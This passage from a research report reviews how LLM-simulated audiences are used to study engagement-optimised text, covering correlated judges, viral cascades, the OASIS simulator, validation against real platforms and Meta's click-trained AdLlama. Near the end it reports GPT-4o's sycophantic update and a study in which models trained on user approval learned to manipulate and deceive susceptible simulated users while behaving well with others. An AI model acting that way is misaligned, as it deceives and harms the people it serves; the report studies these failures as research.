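Adding more simulated readers would hardly help, because the effective number of independent readers cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between readers. If ρ is 0.5, a million simulated readers are equivalent to about two independent ones.

El and Zou did not measure ρ for their personas, but 0.5 is a plausible value. In Squoosh's web-page tests, 16 votes were worth about two independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. Different models also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent,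 the rate would have been about 0.02%. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, on an online-shopping task.

Neither of these results involved personas, which might make one model's answers more varied, but the evidence from simulated surveys is not encouraging. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models each imitated 30 people 20 times. Repeated answers from one persona were nearly identical, and for 29 of the models, the personas differed from each other less than the people did. A persona's average answer was also almost uncorrelated with the answer of the person it was based on (0.05).

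A large panel may also contain many copies of the same reader. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated respondents came from only 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Accounting for the repeated prompts made the typical margin of error about 2.3 times wider, equivalent to having fewer than 100 respondents. Added randomness is a poor substitute for real variety. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that higher randomness settings and longer backstories made personas' opinions more varied mainly by making them less consistent.

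Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured the accuracy of simulated surveys. They count a model as worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. On 961 older survey questions, the best of 16 models was worth 23 respondents, and all 16 together were worth 25. Simulating 16 personas was not consistently better than asking a model to estimate the answer percentages directly.

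Human data helped much more than adding models. On a set of recent polls, adding 12 other models to the best one was worth 1.5 more respondents, while showing the best model real results for three other questions from the same survey was worth about 7. Likes may behave differently from poll answers, but the comparison suggests that El and Zou would gain more from a few human readers than from thousands of extra personas.

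Shared errors are especially harmful in training. If each panel made unrelated mistakes, they would partly cancel out over El and Zou's 1,024 articles, but a taste that all 20 personas share pushes the model in the same direction every time.

### A few posts get most of the views

Attention on social media is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few posts get far more of it than a typical post. In the hour of TikTok posts that Steel and colleagues collected, the average post had about 2,500 views, but the most common number was around 100. More than half of the posts had no comments. *SILC* (2026) reports that in a sample of 2.65 million TikTok videos, 20% had 80% of the views. Users donated the data, so the sample probably misses many videos that hardly anyone watched.

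*Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues, 2026) found lasting inequality of this kind on X, YouTube and Gab, even though Gab moderates much less. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) also found it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the Gini coefficient for upvotes per agent was 0.992. But simulations don't always reproduce the human level of inequality. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports that the most active 1% of users started 5.1% of threads on a simulated forum, compared with 30.4% on the real one.

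Because a few posts can get most of the views, the share of posts that are harmful is a poor guide to how much harmful content people see. Suppose 1,001 of a platform's 50,000 posts are false. A thousand of them get 20 views each, and the other gets 2 million.

| Change | False posts | Share of all posts | Views of false posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 2.0% | 2,020,000 |
| Moderators remove 500 little-seen false posts | 501 | 1.0% | 2,010,000 |
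| Moderators remove the viral false post | 1,000 | 2.0% | 20,000 |

Removing the viral post cuts exposure to harmful posts by 99% but barely changes the share of posts that are harmful, while removing 500 other harmful posts halves that share and cuts exposure by only 0.5%.

A testbed is unlikely to contain a post like that. If one post in 10,000 goes viral, whether true or false, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the roughly 49 posts the disinformation probe flagged after Qwen's training would have included a viral one. The same increase in the flagged rate can also affect one author and a whole platform very differently. Suppose the share of harmful posts rises from 2% to 6%. A company that writes 1,000 posts a month would go from one viral falsehood every 42 years to one every 14, and would probably never notice. A platform with a million posts a day would go from two viral falsehoods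 a day to six.

Both calculations assume that training doesn't change a false post's chance of going viral. An average over a small panel can't show whether this is true.

### How much the post itself explains

Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed in an experiment why very large audiences are hard to predict (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). On their website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", which all started with zero downloads and developed separately.

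Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, judged by their popularity in the independent group, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs could finish at almost any rank. Listing songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid increased both inequality and unpredictability.

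El and Zou's personas are like the independent group, because they never see how many others liked a post. Their votes may measure a post's appeal, but equally appealing posts can reach audiences of very different sizes. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats the design with language-model agents and compares them with the original participants. The agents recommended a fixed number of newly generated songs, whereas people could download as many as they liked, so differences in the size of the effect are hard to interpret.

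In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million tweets from one month to try to predict, before anyone had retweeted a link, how many retweets it would get. Fewer than 3% of the retweet cascades reached ten or more retweeters.

| Information used | Share of variation in cascade size explained |
|---|---|
| Content, including the link's past success | Under 5% |
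| Basic facts about the author, such as follower count | Almost 20% |
| Facts about the author, including past retweets | 42% |
| The same, for tweets with the most complete data | 48% |

Adding content data to the author's record made almost no difference to the predictions. Wording may still matter, because the content data covered things like the topic and the website but not how well the tweet was written. A change in wording can also reliably raise average retweets while explaining little of the difference between individual tweets. But a judge who reads only the text lacks most of the information that helps to predict reach.

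Prediction gets easier once a post has started to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2014) reports strong results for predicting whether Facebook photos would keep spreading, and accuracy improved as more reshares came in. Separate cascades of the same photo still differed greatly in size.

In *When GenAI Meets Fake News* (2025), a classifier that used text and images ranked a viral Reddit cascade above a non-viral one 95.7% of the time. This seems to contradict the weak results for content, but separating viral from non-viral cascades is easier than predicting their size. The classifier also used the average content of all posts in a cascade, including later posts that are not yet available to someone deciding what to post.

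### When a small change makes a large difference

Sharing can also magnify a small improvement in a post. Suppose that each share leads to R further shares on average, with R below 1. One initial share then leads to an average total of

**1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)**

Now suppose training makes every reader 5% more likely to share the post.

| R before | R after | Total shares before | Total shares after | Increase |
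|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.945 | 10.0 | 18.2 | 82% |

The same change in readers' behaviour has a much larger effect on a post that was already close to spreading by itself than on one that hardly spreads. If the posts that gained from this were mainly false, the testbed's relative increase would not be an upper bound.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied when individual reactions are enough to predict a cascade. In their November study, 1,000 agents, which all ran on a small Mistral model, decided whether to share one of four political posts. Each agent was told how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared the post. It decided again whenever more of them shared it, without remembering its earlier decisions.

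The researchers first measured the probability f(m, k) that an agent shares when m of its k contacts have done so. If the agent gets a new chance to share with each additional contact, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

**F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))**

For example, if the first three probabilities were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, F would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50.

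Baumann and Starnini could predict the average size of the cascades well from these probabilities and the structure of the network, including the point at which a post suddenly reached most agents. But they had to account for the number of contacts each agent had, as well as the percentage who had shared. An agent almost never shared a post if 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but if 20 of 100 had, the probability was 20% to 94%, depending on the post. When the researchers ignored the number of contacts, their predictions for the most unequal networks were wrong by 17 to 38% of the population on average.

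This success is compatible with the poor predictions on Twitter. Baumann and Starnini knew the whole network and everything their agents responded to, and they point out that good agreement was to be expected. They also predicted averages over many runs, while Martin and colleagues predicted single cascades of posts by real people. Even in the simulation, individual runs near the tipping point could end in either outcome.

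The method also required many queries, about two million per post, and the results cover only one model and one prompt. El and Zou's personas are given no information about other readers' reactions, so their votes don't correspond to any value of f(m, k) and can't be used to predict a cascade this way.

### A million agents

The simulator OASIS (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit. A database stores the users, their posts and who follows whom. A ranking system selects posts for each agent, and a language model chooses the agent's response, such as liking, reposting, commenting, following or doing nothing. Another component controls which agents are active at a given time.

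On the imitation of X, agents see popular posts from accounts they follow and posts from strangers that match their interests. The imitation of Reddit uses a formula that Reddit has published. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, it amounts to

**score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + t / 45,000**

where t is the time of posting in seconds. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times the net upvotes to rank level with one that appeared 12.5 hours later.

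Yang and colleagues compared OASIS with 198 real Twitter cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated cascades had roughly the right size and breadth, with an error of about 30%, but their chains of reposts were too short. Agents also followed the crowd more than people did. When a Reddit comment started with one dislike, people tended to correct it with upvotes, while agents gave it a lower score.

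The largest run had a million ordinary agents and 196 with many followers. It took up to a week on 24 high-end graphics processors, but covered only 60 steps of three minutes, or three hours of simulated time. On TikTok, Steel and colleagues found that the most common delay between a post and a comment was just under a day. Each ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active at each step, so about 55% of them would have done nothing during the run.

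In this run, Yang and colleagues released a true and a false version of each of four news stories. The false version led to more related posts all four times. If both versions had been equally likely to lead to more posts, there would have been a 1 in 16 chance of this result, so it is weak evidence that falsehood has an advantage. Salganik and colleagues needed eight worlds to see how much luck mattered, while this run had only one. There were also no human cascades of a similar size for comparison.

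Some effects become visible when a simulation has more agents. With 100 agents, an initial dislike on a false post had no clear effect on later comments, but with 10,000 it led to noticeably more disagreement. In another experiment, the agents' advice on a dilemma became more varied as the population grew from 196 to about 10,000. A large population also allows for rare viral posts and for communities that can't form in a panel of 20.

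Adding more agents doesn't make the underlying model more like people. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters simulated every user in these experiments, so its errors could recur throughout the population. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) adds that OASIS's standard agents are short-sighted and learn little from feedback. Scale can even increase the effect of a shared bias, because each agent reacts to what others with the same bias have already done.

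Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, used stronger models and a real Twitter network to imitate Facebook's experiment on voter turnout. Like people on Facebook, their 20,000 agents responded more to messages that showed which friends planned to vote than to a general reminder, but the sizes of the effects did not match. The researchers suggest this is because the simulation lacked offline contact and everyday distractions.

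### One round or many

El and Zou train each model once on the winners of a single set of contests. On a platform, many authors can copy what worked, publish the result and copy again. Suppose false posts inspire w times as many imitations as accurate ones. Their odds, meaning the number of false posts per accurate post, are then multiplied by w in every round:

**odds after n rounds = starting odds × wⁿ**

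If 2% of posts are false at the start, their share develops as follows.

| Rounds | w = 0.9 | w = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 71% |

Posts with an advantage too small to detect in one round can eventually dominate, so one round of training may greatly understate the effect of continuous competition. But w is unlikely to stay constant for 50 rounds, since readers may grow wary and platforms may change their ranking or penalties. If w falls below 1, the same process removes false posts.

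Luck slows this process for a single author. When the owner of the local news page copies last month's most viewed post, that post may have done well by chance. Across thousands of authors, the luck averages out, and even a slight real advantage can spread without anyone knowing about it. A company that runs many accounts can average results across them and learn much faster than the news page.

Researchers could run a testbed for many rounds, but they would need to separate selection from drift. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which the most successful half of a group of agents passed on advice to the next generation. After ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more and agents based on GPT-4o cooperated less. Such changes might come from the way a model rewrites advice, regardless of which agents succeed, so the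 newer study adds a neutral condition without selection. Repeating El and Zou's training for 50 rounds would make such a control even more necessary than it was in the original, because a slight tendency to add figures when rewriting a post could also grow from round to round.

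## How simulated platforms compare with real ones

A simulation can have a feed, moderators and thousands of users and still behave unlike any real platform. Researchers can only check its realism by comparing it with data from people, and some tests are much harder to pass than others. The easiest is whether the simulation looks plausible, for instance whether its threads read as if people had written them. A harder test is whether it reproduces known statistics, such as the number of comments per post on a real forum. The hardest is whether it predicts the effect of a change, such as how much more news people will watch if they are offered more of it.

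Testbeds of engagement training are used to study what happens when an incentive changes, so they need evidence that they can predict the effect of a change. Matching a real platform's statistics is not enough. Two simulated audiences might both like 5% of the posts they see, one because it picks out certain topics and the other because it likes whatever is at the top. Reordering the feed would then change which posts the second audience likes, but would not affect the first audience's choices.

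### How researchers have checked their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg classified the validation checks in the 35 simulation studies they reviewed. Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as the main check. These assessments included the impressions of researchers or paid raters, loose comparisons with well-known social patterns, and sometimes a language model's rating of another model's output. Most studies also used a single run, so they could not show how much their results would vary by chance.

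Matching a well-known pattern is weaker evidence of realism when language models play the users. A model trained on research about echo chambers may produce one because of that training, however the simulated platform works. Larooij and Törnberg also found studies that tested something other than what they were meant to study. Realistic prose is little evidence that a simulation correctly shows how a ranking algorithm affects sharing.

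Repeated runs are rare partly because of their cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a simple run with 100 agents cost $5 at OpenAI's lowest prices in June 2025. Testing ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000, or $100,000 at the prices they give for the more capable GPT-4.1. They searched the literature in March 2025, and some later studies have made much better comparisons.

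### Conversations that look real

People often can't tell a simulated discussion from a real one. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) showed participants a Reddit post with two conversations below it, one real and one written by a language model. Across 1,205 judgements, participants picked the human conversation 61% of the time. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o wrote the other conversation and 56% when Llama 3 70B did.

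Bouleimen and colleagues point out that an error rate of 39% exceeds the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. But guessing would have produced 50%, so participants could tell the difference to some extent. About half of those who did best mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour in the model's version.

Each generated conversation also had the same length and structure as the real one, so the models only had to write the words, not predict how many people would reply or to whom. A testbed could pass this test and still predict incorrectly which posts get attention.

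### Thirty simulated months of one forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, by Tomašević and colleagues, compares a simulation of the technology section of Voat, a Reddit-like site, with statistics from the real forum. The study used 30 runs, each simulating 30 days, and 30 separate 30-day periods from the forum's history. The agents ran on a version of the Mistral model without the usual safety restrictions, because standard models tend to be too polite for a forum where people insult each other.

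The table gives the averages. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and a root post is one that starts a thread.

| Measure | Simulated months | Real months |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Root posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Toxicity, all texts | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Toxicity, root posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
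| Toxicity, comments | 0.161 | about 0.20 |

The simulation matched the forum on users, daily activity and root posts, in that the 99% confidence intervals overlapped. This match is less impressive because Tomašević and colleagues had used data from the same forum to set the rates at which agents joined, left and posted. Nearly all the simulated topics also had a counterpart on Voat, but the agents were sharing links from Voat.

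The real months also varied more than the simulated ones. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the number of root posts varied about four and a half times as much between months on Voat as between runs of the simulation. A simulation like this could estimate an average month well while making an unusually bad month look almost impossible.

Simulated root posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. These errors partly cancelled out, so the overall average toxicity was only 20% too high. But root posts reach more people than comments, because users see them without opening the thread. If a root post got ten times as many views as a comment, the average toxicity per view would be about 0.12 in the simulation and 0.05 on Voat, so the simulation would overstate people's exposure to toxicity by a factor of about 2.5.

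Researchers could lower average toxicity fairly easily, since neutral personas reduced it by 47% in a shorter test. But if the reduction were similar for posts and comments, root posts would still be too toxic and comments would be even further below the real level, so a matching overall average would hide errors in both.

Simulated users were too alike in how many connections they had and how many threads they started. The best-connected 1% had 7.2% of all connections, compared with 20.3% on Voat. A testbed with this flaw will tend to underestimate how much a few very active accounts can affect everyone else.

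### Imitating users in English and German

A simulation that works for one group of users may fail for another. In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) had a small Llama model imitate posts by politicians on X and replies by ordinary users, in English and German. They compared a version given only examples in its prompt with one fine-tuned on such posts and replies.

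Fine-tuning improved English replies much more than German ones. BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.019 to 0.239 for English but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German. Münker and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the larger amount of English text in the model's original training. They had also collected 17.8 million English replies but only 185,000 German ones.

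The difference extends to hateful content. After fine-tuning, the hatefulness of real replies and their imitations correlated at 0.50 in English but only 0.04 in German. Some of this gap may come from the software that measured hatefulness, which Münker and colleagues consider unreliable for German.

They also trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97.8% of the time in English and 70.5% in German, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures are probably too high. The researchers reported the version that scored best on the test data, and they assumed that users had chosen to ignore every post in the collection they hadn't replied to, though some users may never have seen those posts.

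Münker and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate each part of a simulation in the setting where they intend to use it. By that standard, a good match on English political replies is weak evidence that a simulation can match German ones, and probably weak evidence that it can match how English speakers react to news about a factory fire.

### Do simulated users respond to their surroundings?

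To predict the effect of a change, a simulation has to respond to it roughly as people would. Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested this on an imitation of Weibo with 558 agents, whose profiles came from real users. They varied the number of posts an agent saw at once from 7 to 33. They also told some agents that most users typically like posts, told others that most users typically repost them, and told the rest nothing about typical behavior. Each post showed how many likes and reshares other agents had already given it.

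The agents mostly responded as theories of human attention and social influence predict. Without a stated norm, the odds that an agent would engage with a given post were 73% lower in a feed of 33 posts than in a feed of 7. Reposts made up less than 2% of engagement when agents had no information about what was typical, but 62% to 83% when the prompt described reposting as the norm. Popular posts got more engagement. Longer feeds made agents more likely to engage with a post only when the post was already popular and reposting was the norm.

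Peng and colleagues did not compare these effects with human data, so the test gives some evidence of their direction but none of their size. The effect of popularity looks suspiciously large, as it did in the OASIS simulator. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a post's earlier engagement multiplied the odds of further engagement by about 100.

The effect of a longer feed is also ambiguous. In the version where liking was the norm, the reported percentages imply that agents engaged with about two posts out of 7 but at least five out of 33, which is a smaller share but a larger total. People with limited time might not engage with more posts, and without a human comparison we can't tell which response is realistic.

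The norm may have an effect only because the model is following an instruction, since telling a language model that users usually repost is close to telling it to repost. Peng and colleagues argue against this explanation because the effect depended on feed length and post popularity. But a model may follow the same instruction more closely in some prompts than in others.

### A comparison with a YouTube experiment

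*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of a simulated change with that of a similar change on people. The simulation used OASIS with 13,835 agents, all run on gpt-4o-mini, the model El and Zou used as a judge. At each of 20 steps, an agent saw 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. The control group saw random feeds, while four other groups saw feeds in which posts from reliable news outlets replaced some of the posts.

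| Version of the feed | News posts per feed | News reactions per step | News share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2.5 | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 4.5 | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 2.5 | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added in first and third place | 2.5 | 1.62 | 40.8% |

For the human side, they used a field experiment by Yu and colleagues, who had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. It increased the news share of the videos people watched by 16.29 percentage points. Since the two studies added different amounts of news, Li and colleagues divided each effect by the increase in exposure:

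**gain per unit of exposure = increase in news share of engagement / increase in news share of the feed**

| | Increase in feed share | Increase in engagement share | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Agents, four posts added | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |

The simulation got the direction of the effect right and came close on the gain per unit. This is the strongest kind of test because it concerns the effect of a change, but several differences between the studies weaken the match. YouTube users chose videos to watch, while the agents reacted to short posts. A person can watch a news video to the end without liking it or commenting, so the two studies measured different behaviour.

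The human figure also depends on how one measures exposure. Yu and colleagues reported that the news share of recommendations rose by about 8.73 points. Li and colleagues recalculated the increase from the public data as 11.99 points, so that it covered the same users and days as the effect on viewing. This is a reasonable choice, but the original 8.73 would have given a gain of 1.87 per unit, well above both simulated results.

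A gain near 1 is also easy to achieve. If agents reacted to posts at random, news would get the same share of reactions as its share of the feed, and the gain would be exactly 1. The test therefore has to distinguish a realistic audience, with a gain of 1.36, from a random one. The version with two added posts does well by this standard. But the version with four, which is closer to the YouTube experiment in how much news it added, has a gain of 1.11, closer to the random audience than to the human one.

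Li and colleagues also excluded from their analysis the 1,165 of their 15,000 agents that never reacted to anything. This left 2,447 agents in the control group and between 2,827 and 2,878 in each of the others. If the groups were about equal at the start, the control group lost about 18% of its agents and the others lost 4% to 6%, so the remaining groups are not strictly comparable. The remaining agents reacted to something in 98.8% of the feeds they saw, so they were probably far more active than people.

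### The first posts in the prompt

Moving two news posts to the top of the feed had by far the largest effect. Agents reacted to news about seven times as often as when the same number of news posts appeared in random positions. Li and colleagues suggest that position may therefore matter more than the amount of news or its apparent source.

But the agents reacted to almost anything at the top. In the control group, they engaged with 85% of ordinary posts in first place and with only 0.7% of posts in eleventh place or lower. The first three posts got 70% of all reactions. People also pay more attention to posts near the top, but they scroll through a feed one screen at a time. Each agent received all 40 posts in a single prompt. Language models use some parts of a long prompt more than others, and Li and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the effect.

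Researchers could separate the two explanations by labelling each post with its place in the feed and then shuffling the order of the posts in the prompt. If agents still favoured the post labelled as first, they would be responding to its rank. If they favoured whichever post the prompt listed first, the result would provide little evidence about people.

This problem also affects the comparison with YouTube. An agent that liked the first three posts in every feed without reading them would have a gain of about 1 when news appears in random places, so its response to added news would seem fairly realistic. It would also respond very strongly when someone moved news to the top. The YouTube experiment therefore provides little support for the result about position, and Li and colleagues know of no comparable human study of either that change or the celebrity names. The ranking of the interventions,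 which would be the most useful result for a platform, remains untested.

### Matches so far, and the missing test of harm

Simulations have matched real platforms mostly on averages and the direction of effects. The Voat simulation reproduced the number of users and root posts after calibration to the same forum, and Li and colleagues' agents reacted more to news when there was more of it. Simulations match less well on features that matter more for estimating harm, such as how much influence the most active users have, how bad an unusual month can be, and which texts contain the abuse.

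None of these studies has shown that a change increases a harm by about as much on a real platform as in the simulation. Li and colleagues tested a benefit, and success there may not carry over to harms. They note that language models tend to prefer accurate information whatever their persona, which could exaggerate engagement with reliable news and understate engagement with falsehoods, as may have happened in MOSAIC. The Voat study compared levels of toxicity, not the effect of a change. El and Zou's test with human shoppers involved a change, the training of the model, but measured only whether people preferred the result.

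*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using simulated interventions to generate hypotheses and as pre-tests for field experiments, not as substitutes for them. Field experiments have already measured the effects of some harmful changes, such as the hostile posts that Piccardi and colleagues added to people's feeds, so researchers could test directly whether simulated users change by a similar amount. But the model's training data may describe a published experiment, and researchers who know the result can adjust the simulation until it matches. A more convincing test, which Li and colleagues suggest, would be to record the simulation's prediction before running a new experiment with people.

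## Text optimised for real audiences

El and Zou explain their results by arguing that training a model on an audience's choices makes its text more popular, and that the model learns to write more false or harmful text because the audience sometimes prefers it. Parts of this explanation can be checked without a simulation, because companies already train some models on people's reactions and researchers can see what people react to on live platforms.

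### An advertising model trained on clicks

Facebook offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained AdLlama, a model for this tool, to write text that people click on. All of the researchers work or used to work for Meta.

They began with past ads for which advertisers had written several texts but kept the image and target audience the same. From these they made about 7 million pairs of texts, each with at least 2,000 views, and trained a reward model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate. If r₁ and r₂ are its scores for the two texts, the predicted probability that the first text wins is

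**P(first text wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))**

Equal scores give each text a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the first text a 73% chance.

AdLlama's reward model ordered about 57% of new pairs correctly. In Maiorano's headline experiment, the persona panel ordered about 54% of pairs correctly and the generic reader about 67%, so the reward model was not especially accurate by that standard. But its task was harder, because Maiorano used only tests with clear winners. Many of the winners in Meta's data must have won by luck, since a text with 2,000 views and a click rate of 3% gets only about 60 clicks.

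Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to maximise the average of

**score − β × KL divergence − α × length**

The second term keeps the model close to its starting point, and the third discourages long texts. As in El and Zou's training, there is no term for truth. The score kept rising with further training, but the text eventually became repetitive or irrelevant, a case of over-optimisation. The researchers therefore used a second reward model and some human ratings to choose which version to release.

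In a ten-week trial in early 2024, 34,849 US advertisers randomly received either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a set of chosen ads. They created about 640,000 ad variations. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (p = 0.0296). The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be tiny or about twice the estimate.

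The AdLlama trial is better evidence than El and Zou's test with human shoppers that optimised text can persuade real people, because Facebook users clicked on actual ads instead of stating a preference. It also suggests that a fairly weak judge can still be useful for training a model. The wording may not account for the whole gain, though. Advertisers with AdLlama used 18.5% more variations, which gave Facebook's software more to choose from when it favoured the best performers. On the other hand, the click rates include ads whose owners used none of the suggestions, which makes the effect of the text look smaller.

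### Advertisers and ad review

Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, views, and the number of ads and variations. They did not measure truthfulness, so their experiment can't show whether AdLlama made misleading ads more or less common.

Even if the model did learn to mislead, advertisers would still decide which of its suggestions to use. They can choose up to five texts, edit them, or ignore them all. Suppose ads with discounts get more clicks, and the model adds "20% off" to an ad for a bookshop that isn't having a sale. The owner would probably delete it, because customers would ask for the discount. But the owner might keep an unsupported claim that the shop is the most popular in town. Advertisers are therefore likely to remove falsehoods that cost them money more reliably than ones that mislead only their customers.

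The experiment also did not examine Facebook's review of ads, but any review would affect the training data as well as the finished ads. An ad that Facebook rejected before it ran would have no views, so it could not be among the 7 million pairs. The reward model therefore learned only from claims that an advertiser chose to publish and Facebook allowed, whereas El and Zou's models learned from their own unscreened drafts. But without rejected ads in its training data, the reward model had no chance to learn which claims are unacceptable, and it might give a high score to one that AdLlama invented.

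### Flattery in ChatGPT

A model trained partly on user feedback proved harmful in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

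A simple formula shows how that can happen:

**reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × user approval**

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 | Honest |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Flattering |
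| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Flattering |

El and Zou's training corresponds to the last row because it rewards only the audience's approval. A company that also rewards accuracy might see no increase in harm until approval passes some threshold, and a testbed that rewards only approval can't show where that threshold is.

OpenAI's account does not prove that the ratings caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI did not report a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

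The account is more informative about why OpenAI missed the problem. Before the release, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and most automated tests looked good. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. El and Zou's test with human shoppers has the same limitation because it measured only preference.

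The comparison with social media has other limits. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, so agreeing with them is an obvious way to earn approval. Someone writing a social-media post addresses many people at once and can't flatter each of them personally. The harm in the ChatGPT case was also closer to the encouragement of unsafe behaviour, which hardly rose in El and Zou's social-media task, than to the invented numbers that their disinformation probe detects.

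OpenAI also corrected the problem quickly. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and excessive praise is easy to notice. But readers who see a slightly wrong casualty figure may have no reason to complain.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had seen related behaviour in a testbed several months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), they trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users to get it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to target them and behave appropriately with everyone else. Such a problem would barely change an average satisfaction score, whether the users were simulated or real.

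### AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn

The LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues bears on whether a live platform rewards authors for using AI, which could lead them to use it more. The study did not involve a model trained on the platform's engagement data.

The researchers collected about 1.4 million posts from June 2025 to February 2026 and kept the 995,629 that had at least 50 words. They scored each post with software that estimates, from 0 to 1, how much AI contributed to a text. Their main comparison used 559,149 posts by people who had written at least two. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got about 1.5% more reactions and comments. The median post in the collection had 76 reactions and comments, so the difference is about one more.

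The score must partly measure style, because posts from before the release of ChatGPT averaged 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent ones. It is therefore not a percentage of AI-written text.

Wu and colleagues then estimated how much of the 1.5% went along with other features of the posts. For each feature, they multiplied its change with the AI score by the change in engagement that went with the feature. For example, a post with a score 0.1 higher was 3.0% longer, and each 1% of extra length went with about 0.31% more engagement:

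**3.0% × 0.31 ≈ 0.9%**

Length therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the 1.5%.

| Feature of posts with higher AI scores | Share of the extra engagement |
|---|---|
| Greater length | 59.9% |
| Fewer links | 34.0% |
| Requests for engagement | 4.8% |
| Differences in bullet points, emoji and hashtags | −3.2% |
| Less positive tone | −3.1% |
| Not explained by these features | 7.6% |

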